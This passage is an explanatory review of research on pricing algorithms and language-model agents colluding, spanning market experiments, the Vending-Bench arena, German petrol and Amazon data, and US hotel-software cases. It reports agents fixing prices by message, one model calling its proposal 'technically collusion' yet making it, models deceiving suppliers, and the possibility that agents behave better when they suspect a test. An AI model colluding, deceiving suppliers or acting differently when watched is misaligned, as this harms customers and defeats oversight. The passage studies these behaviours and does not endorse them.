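| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the joint-profit price of 2.00, though agents might choose a round number for other reasons. Four sellers raised prices about as much as two sellers did but ended up further from the joint-profit price. The five sellers never converged on a price, so the table shows the lowest price among them in the last round, and their average must have been higher. Adding sellers made coordination slower and less complete, but even five sellers did not come close to competitive pricing.

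The agents also failed to coordinate with Q-learning programs. Prices were 8% above the competitive level when the program kept learning and 2% above it when its rule was frozen. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning programs cannot interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate. A simpler explanation for the programs that kept learning is that 1,000 rounds were far too few. The experiment shows that a language model and a learning program don't collude quickly, but it was too short to show whether they eventually would.

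Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version had almost no effect on the final price, which was 21% above the competitive level. The price took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The larger model led and the smaller one followed.

### Four companies' models in one market

Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' goals and information but did not mix language models from different companies in one market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee instead gave agents from different companies the same goal and data. The four sellers were cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, all set to minimum reasoning. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run, using a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximizes joint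 profit is 2.05.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
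| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

Changing only the model could raise a market's extra profit from almost none to nearly the maximum. GPT's profit gain was negative mostly because its sellers charged so much that customers stopped buying, not because they competed fiercely. They typically planned to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so prices across the market drifted with whichever seller had moved last. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep almost any market from settling.

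Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Averaged over all combinations, the profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with Gemini and either Claude or DeepSeek had a higher profit gain than the average of the two models' uniform markets, while markets with Claude and DeepSeek had a lower one. Lee traces this to the opening rounds. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models nearly stopped reacting, so markets that started at higher prices usually settled at higher prices.

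Most of these differences between mixtures are uncertain. For example, the combination of Gemini and GPT had a profit gain of 0.05 on the first day of the experiment and 0.65 on the second, with identical settings. The clearest result is that the market with one seller of each kind was less profitable than the average uniform market.

The model that kept prices up gained less than its rival. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, which gave the Gemini sellers a profit gain of 0.59 and the DeepSeek sellers 0.87. A price leader also earns less than its follower in the two-seller example, and Fish and colleagues' agents with the profit prompt likewise earned less than their rivals with the volume prompt.

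The DeepSeek sellers kept this advantage because the other sellers rarely punished them. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. A seller that charged 1.50 while the other three stayed at the joint-profit price would earn 0.34 instead of 0.20. If the others rarely responded, undercutting would be profitable for many rounds. The high prices in these markets therefore look more like inertia than tacit collusion.

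The clearest cases are four runs in which four Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Each seller earned about 0.03 per round, less than half the competitive profit. Any one of them could have cut its price to 2.00 and earned 0.49 until the others reacted. The agents nevertheless described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had reason to leave.

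### Does mixing agents break collusion?

The two studies seem to disagree because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when sellers had different goals or different data. When they changed only the size of the model, prices stayed high, which fits Lee's finding that different models can coordinate if their goals and data are the same. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, and pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

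Together, the studies give little reason to expect high prices to disappear just because competitors buy their models from different companies. Prices depend more on how each agent sets its first prices, when it stops adjusting them, and whether it has the same goal and data as its rivals. Competing firms may well differ in all these respects at once, but neither study tests such a market.

Having more sellers also protects less against collusion than Keppo and colleagues' results suggest. In their experiment, prices fell when a fourth DeepSeek seller joined, but Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers earned more than 70% of the available extra profit in groups of four.

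### How the agent connects to the market

The same model, given the same goal, can behave differently depending on how a firm uses it. In most of these experiments, the model reads a table of past prices and chooses a new price every round. Calling a large model for every price change is expensive, so a firm might instead have it write instructions that the firm's software follows for a while.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a market where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Two agents that saw the full price history and chose one price per round kept prices high. In the other set-up, which is cheaper to run, the model received a summary of how well its own past prices had done. Every 25 rounds it assigned a probability to each possible price, and the software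 drew prices at random using those probabilities. Two agents of this kind moved towards the competitive price.

An agent given the raw history can easily see that both sellers have been charging the same high price and continue to charge it. An agent given a summary of its own profits mainly sees that its highest prices earned little whenever a rival charged less, so it shifts towards lower ones. Bichler and colleagues could imitate this behaviour with a simple algorithm that favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones, so competing in this way doesn't require sophisticated reasoning about rivals. But the two set-ups differ in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

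When one agent of each kind competed, prices sometimes never settled. In these runs the second agent chose new probabilities every round and could not see its rival's prices. The first agent, which had the full history, set a high price, and the second learned to charge somewhat less and took the customers. The first agent then briefly lowered its price to win some sales before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". It resembles an Edgeworth cycle, except that the first agent raises its price to lead its rival upwards and can do so long before prices have fallen to cost.

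The experiments also tested whether firms would want to use language-model agents. When ordinary learning algorithms that see only their own profits competed with one another, prices took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to approach the competitive level. Language-model agents earned more than these algorithms by exploiting the algorithms' long period of experimentation. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could work out from the rival's price what every other price would have earned. Sellers facing slow learners therefore have the strongest reason to adopt language models, and if their rivals do the same, prices can end up higher than before.

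### Agreements by message

So far, the agents could influence each other only through their prices. If they can also exchange messages, they can collude explicitly rather than tacitly, as human cartels do, by proposing a price, agreeing on it and complaining when somebody breaks the agreement.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices. When a bid was at least as high as an ask, the two traded at the average of their prices. In half the sessions of the first experiment, sellers could send one message per round to all other sellers.

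When the sellers could exchange messages, they planned more coordination, asked for higher prices, and set increasingly similar ones. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. But their total profit was lower, at $451 instead of $613, so they must have sold fewer lots. They had agreed on asking prices that many buyers would not pay. Both differences are uncertain because there were only ten sessions of each kind.

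Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand. A trade at $95 could simply mean that the sellers bargained well. Comparing sessions with and without messages is therefore more informative than checking whether prices exceeded $90.

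Pressure had a larger effect than messages. When the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26, although total profit was again lower, at $378. A warning that a supervisor was reading the messages reduced the price to $86.24. With both the threat and the warning, the price was $96.16, so the warning made almost no difference once the agents were under pressure to earn more per sale.

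In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed on price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Nobody had told the agents to use the channel to coordinate prices.

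Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers, and Anthropic concludes that they still colluded. Equal prices alone do not establish collusion, because sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price if they had undercut each other down to cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale cost of 10, which is needed to support the conclusion.

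Anthropic attributes the collusion to how similarly its agents behave, but similarity does not always help them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's payoff.

### Price floors in the vending-machine business

Agreements are harder to keep when agents run a whole business for a long time. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, language models manage competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They order stock, set prices and can email each other.

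In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel in the arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, describes five later runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices in these runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

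In the July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Vending Times reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi one. The agents apparently responded to the short-run profit from undercutting an agreed price. But they could keep renegotiating, so a broken agreement did not necessarily end cooperation.

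Opus 5 broke the most agreements but finished behind Sol. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. When each model ran a machine without competitors, Sol averaged $9,619 and Opus 5 $11,182, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Both therefore earned less in competition than alone, despite their agreements.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three newer models played four arena games in September and did not collude, although all of them deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530. The models finished with 73% to 88% of what they had earned without competitors, compared with 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for Opus 5 in July. This comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the July agreements did much to raise the earnings of the agents that made them.

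Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped colluding. Models that never propose an agreement may still keep prices high by watching each other, as Fish and colleagues' agents did.

### Would agents behave the same way outside an experiment?

Some agents may recognise that they are in an experiment. Lee's prompt tells each agent that four firms sell one product each and that "the game lasts an unknown number of rounds", which sounds more like an economics exercise than a business. Agrawal and colleagues tried to make their market more realistic by calling the rounds hours. Fish and colleagues say that models may have learned about pricing agents from research papers, including Fish and colleagues' own. Some of Anand and colleagues' simulated investors recognised a global game. A model that recognises a pricing exercise in the same way might reproduce the answer it associates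 with that exercise.

This could change the results in either direction. An agent that thinks it is playing a game may treat price fixing as a legitimate move, like bluffing in poker, even if it would avoid it in a real business. An agent that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. The absence of collusion in the September arena games is consistent with both genuine restraint and suspicion of a test.

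Suspicion that the market is artificial seems more likely to affect explicit agreements than silent coordination. An email proposing a minimum price is easy to recognise as wrong, while keeping a price that has worked well looks like ordinary business. Results on silent coordination may therefore carry over better to real markets in this respect. Researchers could test this by running the same market with and without signs that it is artificial.

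### What stated reasoning can prove

The agents sometimes discuss collusion explicitly in their written reasoning. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 wrote, before proposing an agreement, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant". This shows at least that the model could identify the proposal as collusion and made it anyway, which price data alone could not show. It does not prove that the expected payoff was the real reason for the proposal.

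Reasoning about silent coordination is much harder to interpret, because the same words can accompany different behaviour. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents that wrote more about avoiding price wars charged higher prices, but Lee found no such pattern across models. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in their notes in 53% of rounds and Claude sellers in 4%, yet a group of four Claude sellers charged much more than a group of four DeepSeek sellers. DeepSeek sellers also used "collusion" or a related word more often than sellers running any other model. Searching the notes for suspicious words would therefore have flagged the DeepSeek sellers, even though their prices were the lowest of any single-model group.

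Planting sentences, as Fish and colleagues did, is more reliable because it shows whether a thought changes the price, but it requires access to the agent and the ability to rerun its decisions. Asking a model whether it would collude is not a substitute. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. ChatGPT may well refuse to organise a cartel, but the GPT-4 agents charged high prices without anyone asking them to collude.

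## Evidence from real markets

Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a public database within a minute. Regulators introduced the rule partly because they were worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help motorists find cheap fuel, but it also lets pricing software follow every nearby rival almost in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used the data for the first large study of what happens to margins when real firms adopt such software.

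### Which petrol stations use software?

Stations don't disclose whether they use pricing software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from how the stations set prices. For each of 16,027 stations, they used prices from 2016 to 2018 to find the week with the sharpest break in each of three measures: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other.

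About a fifth of the stations (3,323) met this test. More than half of their breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available, according to the trade press. The typical break was modest, with stations going from six price changes a day to nine, or cutting their response time to a rival from 64 minutes to 54.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. A good manager, for example, might both buy the software and run a more profitable station. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's *other* stations that had done so. Headquarters often provide training and subsidies for new technology, and are unlikely to base such decisions on conditions at a single station.

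The table shows the estimated effect on margins, which averaged about 8.3 cents per litre without the software. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Market | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with competitors | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
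| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

When both stations in a two-station market adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose by 38%. Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

If the software only helped stations predict demand or track wholesale prices, stations without competitors should have gained from it too. Assad and colleagues found no significant gain for them and concluded that the software affects competition. But the range for stations without competitors includes the whole range for those with competitors, which weakens this comparison. The last two rows are better evidence, since their ranges barely touch, but only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters.

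### Why both stations had to adopt

A station that responds quickly to price cuts leaves its rival little time to profit from undercutting. But if only one station responds quickly, it can still undercut the slower one.

The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. Where both had adopted, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes. Part of this increase follows from the definition of an adopter, because a faster response to rivals was one of the three signs of adoption. Stations did not become quicker to follow price increases, which is more informative because a seller that simply made the most profitable reply each time would follow its rival in both directions.

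Undercutting also became rarer. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10% of days. Adoption by both stations reduced this share by an estimated 13 percentage points. This estimate can't be taken literally because it exceeds the 10% baseline, but it suggests that undercutting nearly stopped.

### A year's delay

Margins rose gradually after the second station adopted. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 95% level.

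Assad and colleagues think the programs were gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers did. They argue that if the programs had been charging high prices by mistake, margins would have started high and fallen as the programs improved. Some mistakes would produce that pattern, but not all. Baek and colleagues' sellers misjudge demand because they ignore their rivals, and they raise their prices step by step.

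People can also take a long time to coordinate. The study mentions vitamin cartels in the 1990s that needed several years to raise prices, and a similarly slow change among Australian petrol retailers. German station owners might have noticed that price cuts no longer worked and adjusted their software's settings, although one software company says that 80–90% of owners keep the defaults, which makes this less likely. The delay is good evidence of learning, but it doesn't establish that the programs did the learning.

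### How firm is the estimate?

The estimated effect has changed between versions of the study. Where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose by 28% in Assad and colleagues' earlier working paper and by 38% in the 2021 version. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2023 summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, puts the rise at almost 40% for markets with two or three stations. MSI's announcement of a 2024 webinar by Ershov gives 30%.

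The method also changed. Clark and Ershov describe four signs of adoption instead of three, including how strongly a station's prices respond to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. The version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024 still shows the main pattern, that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if every station adopts.

A more serious concern is that a brand may have made other changes when it adopted the software. If headquarters bought the software as part of a new strategy of avoiding price wars, the brand's stations would have raised their margins anyway, and the method would count that increase as an effect of the software. The increase would be largest where both stations' brands had changed strategy.

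It is also unclear which software the stations used. Assad and colleagues based their signs of adoption partly on advertising by a2i Systems, a Danish company that a German trade magazine had described as active in Germany. The company later told them it had never operated there.

### Amazon sellers that invite rivals to follow

On Amazon, several sellers often offer the same product on a single page, and most customers buy the offer that Amazon features, which is usually the cheapest. Many sellers rent software that slightly undercuts the cheapest rival until it reaches a minimum price. If two sellers do this, the price soon falls to the higher of their two minimums or below. Some sellers therefore have their software raise the price back to a maximum once it reaches the minimum, hoping that the rival will follow. Repricing companies call this *resetting*.

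*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) measured the effects of both practices. Sellers that started using a repricing tool cut their own prices by 16.9%, and market prices fell by 9.7%. But when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If both effects applied to the same market, they would roughly cancel out.

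An earlier version of the study used a technical fault to test whether resets cause rivals to raise their prices. The repricing company's system was sometimes overloaded and skipped scheduled resets. On days when a reset went ahead, the seller's price was 7.7% higher than on days when the system skipped it, and competitors' prices were 1.2% higher. Sellers that reset once a day almost always did so at night, most often around 4 am, when a high price loses few sales.

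An example in the same version shows why resetting is profitable. Two sellers of an identical product take turns choosing whole-number prices. The product costs nothing to supply, and the seller with the lower price, p, serves all 20 − p customers. If the sellers acted as one firm, they would charge 10 and earn 100 per round.

Seller 2's program always undercuts by 1. Seller 1's program does the same, but instead of going down to 4 it returns to 16. After each reset, the lowest price falls from 15 to 5 in steps of 1, then stays at 5 for one more round while seller 1 resets. This lowest price averages 9.6, close to the joint-profit price. Seller 1 earns 38 per round and seller 2 earns 50. Both would earn almost nothing if neither reset.

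These cycles resemble Maskin and Tirole's, except that seller 1 always raises its price first, so neither seller has to wait at the lowest price for the other to do so. Seller 1 can rely on seller 2 to follow because seller 2's program is committed to charging just below seller 1's price, however high that is. As in the earlier examples, the follower gains more than the price leader.

These programs do not learn. Merchants choose the rule and its limits, and any learning is done by the merchants and the companies that design the software. Musolff's model suggests that prices could rise considerably if more sellers adopted resetting. But cycles were still relatively rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller that used a repricing tool. So far, there is better evidence that these tools lower prices on Amazon than that they raise them.

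### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay based their theory of unequal pricing speed on hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs, which they collected from five major online retailers. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* names Amazon and Walmart.com among them. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but some did so more often than others, and Brown and MacKay found that the faster ones appeared to use automated rules.

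The data show that retailers differ in speed and that the fastest had the lowest prices, but not that unequal speed raised prices. That claim comes from the theoretical model, which fits the observed pattern but isn't the only possible explanation for it. For example, a retailer with low costs might charge less and also invest more in technology.

Differences in speed could persist because faster repricing costs more. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown describe a company that charges $249 a month for software that responds to rivals within 90 seconds, and $79 a month for hourly repricing. Two sellers using the same software supplier can therefore react at very different speeds.

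The German data seem to contradict the theory that unequal speed raises prices, but they are a weak test of what happens when one seller is far faster than another. Margins did not clearly rise when only one of two stations adopted, and Assad and colleagues conclude that the model does not apply to petrol stations. However, the stations cut their response time only from 64 minutes to 54, a much smaller difference than between 90 seconds and an hour. The estimate for a single adopter is also too imprecise to rule out a rise of up to 0.8 cents.

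### Hotel managers who ignore advice

Software often recommends a price and leaves the decision to a person. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026) studied this arrangement in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, using detailed hotel-room price data. Their related paper, *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, describes the hotels as mid-sized and European and the recommendations as non-binding.

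The managers often took a long time to change their prices. According to PLUS's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from Wagner's university in Salzburg, they received so many recommendations that they struggled to keep up. When managers are slow to act, the software can get a better result by distorting its advice. Suppose a room is priced at €100, the best price is €110, and the manager ignores any suggested change of less than €15. To get the manager to act, a program might recommend €115, which is too high but closer to the best price than €100.

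Garcia and colleagues use a theoretical model to show that the recommendations are biased in equilibrium and lead managers to set worse prices. They then estimate how much hotels lose from this bias and how much they could gain by fully automating their prices.

The software in this study anticipates its own user rather than a competitor. The results still matter for collusion, because a hotel whose manager takes days to act on a recommendation cannot quickly punish a rival that undercuts it. A researcher who knows only that two hotels have bought pricing software could greatly overestimate how fast they respond to each other. But coordination is still possible when managers are slow. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over hotel and rental software allege that the recommendations themselves kept prices high.

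German petrol stations may be closer to full automation. Clark and Ershov report that software developers say a large majority of their customers let the software set prices without human intervention.

### How a book came to cost $23 million

The two rules behind the $23 million fly-genetics book of 2011 had no such human check. Suppose the second seller, whose multiplier was 1.27, starts at $50. The first, whose multiplier was 0.9983, charges $49.92. The second answers with $63.39, the first with $63.28 and the second with $80.37. After n full rounds, the second seller's price is

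50 × (0.9983 × 1.27)ⁿ, or about 50 × 1.268ⁿ dollars.

The price passes $23 million after about 55 rounds, or eight weeks at one round a day. When the more expensive copy peaked at $23.7 million, the other cost about $18.7 million.

Prices rose quickly because of the 27% markup, but they would have risen with a much smaller one. Prices grow without limit whenever the product of the two sellers' multipliers is greater than 1. The first seller's multiplier was 0.9983, so any markup above 0.17% by the second seller is enough. With a 1% markup, prices would have doubled every 84 rounds. If the second seller had matched its rival's price exactly, both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero.

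Each rule makes some sense on its own. The first seller wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. The second may not have owned a copy. If so, it would have had to buy the first seller's book to fill an order, and needed a margin to cover the cost. But neither rule depended on what customers would pay. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, just as the limits in the resetting programs bound their cycles.

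### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Fixed rules also played a large part in the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report later that year, the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash to a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

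High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to resell them. As other buyers withdrew, these traders increasingly sold to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

This trading made the market look busy, so the selling program sped up. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume requires total trading of about 833,000 contracts, which takes 83 minutes if the market trades 10,000 a minute and 21 minutes if it trades 40,000. The actual sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours. The contract price fell by over 5% in less than five minutes. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

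Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and two co-authors later examined records of individual trades and found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. This suggests that the traders made the crash worse by following their usual strategy in unusual conditions, rather than by learning or planning a new one.

A British trader, Navinder Sarao, was also active that day and later pleaded guilty to *spoofing*, placing orders while intending to cancel them. Large fake sell orders can lead other traders' programs to predict a fall and sell, so Sarao was exploiting how others would react. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

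### What prices alone cannot show

Like the petrol study, most studies of real markets have to infer who uses pricing software. Researchers can look for sellers whose prices closely track a rival's, as Chen and colleagues did on Amazon in 2016, but this method finds only sellers that follow simple, visible rules. A seller whose program had learned to keep its price steady while its rivals did the same might look like a seller with no program.

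A rise in shared costs can also make competition look like collusion. If each unit in the two-seller market cost 3 to produce instead of nothing, the competitive price would rise from 4 to 6, which is the joint-profit price when production is free. An observer unaware of the cost increase might suspect collusion, even though the sellers' margin had fallen from 4 to 3. Assad and colleagues largely avoid this problem by subtracting regional wholesale prices from retail prices, but comparable cost data are rare for online shops.

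If competitors buy software from the same supplier, their prices may rise together because the supplier combines their data or gives them all similar advice, even if no program learns how its rivals react. Clark and Ershov accept that their data cannot distinguish this from separate programs learning to coordinate, and recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software petrol stations use.

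A more direct approach is to enter the market and deliberately change a price, as researchers do in simulations. Bramante (2024) did this for a doctoral thesis, running a custom repricing program on Amazon to study how commercial repricers affect competition.

Not all newer data link algorithms to higher prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that the association between algorithm use and prices becomes more negative as it gets harder for customers to compare products. One possible reason is that online sellers also bid against each other for advertising. If their algorithms learn to bid less, the sellers save money and can charge less. Coordination between algorithms could then benefit customers at the expense of the platform that sells the advertising.

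Researchers describe the evidence quite differently. In March 2026, the CMA counted only "a few" real-world studies and named two, on German petrol and Amazon repricing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial", but relies mainly on the same two studies and Brown and MacKay's. The CMA's description seems more accurate, because only the petrol study links higher margins to adoption by every competitor, and repricing tools on Amazon initially lowered prices.

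These studies also largely predate language-model agents. The petrol data end in 2018 and the Amazon repricing data in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Newer software may raise margins faster than the earlier software, which took a year. Fish and colleagues' agents needed at most 300 rounds, or about five weeks at the nine price changes a day that German stations typically made after a break.

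## Court cases and laws on algorithmic coordination

Whether higher margins like those Assad and colleagues found at German petrol stations break competition law usually depends on how rivals arrived at them. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts take this to require an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU also bans "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. But the EU's highest court has held since the 1970s that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and what it expects them to do.

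Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 6. Their managers have an illegal agreement if they promised each other to stay at 6, even with a nod or through a middleman, but not if each merely worked out that undercutting would start a price war.

In some of the best-known cases, firms agreed on prices and then used software to carry out the agreement. The CMA describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set their repricing software accordingly, which was plainly illegal. The harder cases concern competitors that bought pricing software from the same company. Neither kind involves programs that learned to coordinate on their own.

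### Las Vegas: separate licences for the same software

Two groups of hotel guests sued over software from one vendor, Cendyn. Its main program, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day and can upload them to a hotel's booking system automatically. Cendyn advertised that hotels accept its recommendations 90% of the time.

The first group of guests had stayed on the Las Vegas Strip, where the hotels adopted the software one by one between 2004 and about 2014. The guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's prices. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. After a lower court found no plausible agreement among the hotels, the guests dropped this claim on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences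 with Cendyn had together raised prices.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). It reasoned that a licence obliges a hotel to pay for software but leaves it free to charge what it likes. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

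This comparison works for a program that recommends the most profitable reply to rivals' current prices. In the two-seller market, two such programs would bring both sellers' prices to 4. The comparison works less well for a program that has learned to punish price cuts, because a hotel whose rivals use that program has less to gain from undercutting them. But this would also be true if each hotel had bought such a program from a different company, and the court treats that kind of independent adaptation as lawful.

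The judges said their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information among its customers, which the guests had not alleged. They also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a vendor binding control over its prices.

The Ninth Circuit panel said that hotels which agreed to follow Cendyn's advice would undoubtedly break the law, but its ruling protects shared software that raises prices without such an agreement or any exchange of data. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* overstates the ruling's effect when it objects that shared pricing software would be exempt from antitrust scrutiny. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

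### Atlantic City: an alleged pool of confidential data

The second group of guests had stayed at casino hotels in Atlantic City. In an opinion of 29 July, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed a lower court's dismissal of their case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), and let it proceed.

These guests did allege a rim. According to their complaint, each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy, which are not public, and the software pooled the competing hotels' data to recommend a price to each. Every hotel allegedly knew that the others were doing this. The guests also claim that Cendyn told hotels to override its prices only in "extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did so.

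Similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove an agreement, because each may have made the same decision independently. US courts therefore look for *plus factors*, such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

The court relied on the hotels' prices as evidence that they acted against their self-interest. From 2017 to 2019, the hotels' room revenue allegedly rose by about 22% while occupancy fell by 8%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more. A casino hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, since guests also gamble. In 2019, casinos brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue and rooms only about 19%. Yet the hotels did not cut prices. The judges concluded that this conduct supports an inference of collusion and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation".

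The hotels might instead have attracted guests who spend more, or found that lower prices brought in few additional gamblers. They might also have colluded tacitly, which raises prices and reduces sales just as an agreement does. The court acknowledged that in a market with few sellers, a motive to collude and a reluctance to undercut may only reflect that each seller expects the others to respond.

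The alleged data exchange is stronger evidence, because a hotel acting alone would have little reason to let competitors benefit from its confidential prices and occupancy. The judges quoted a test by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC: if it would be wrong for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm too.

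### Why the two courts reached different results

Both courts were deciding whether a complaint could proceed, so they had to assume that the facts alleged in it were true, and neither examined how the software works.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Confidential data | No claim that one hotel's data affected another's recommended price | Cendyn allegedly combined the hotels' data |
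| Alleged acceptance of recommendations | 90% | 90% |
| How the court interpreted the 90% | Hotels may trust the advice or find it convenient | Supports an inference of agreement |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case proceeds |

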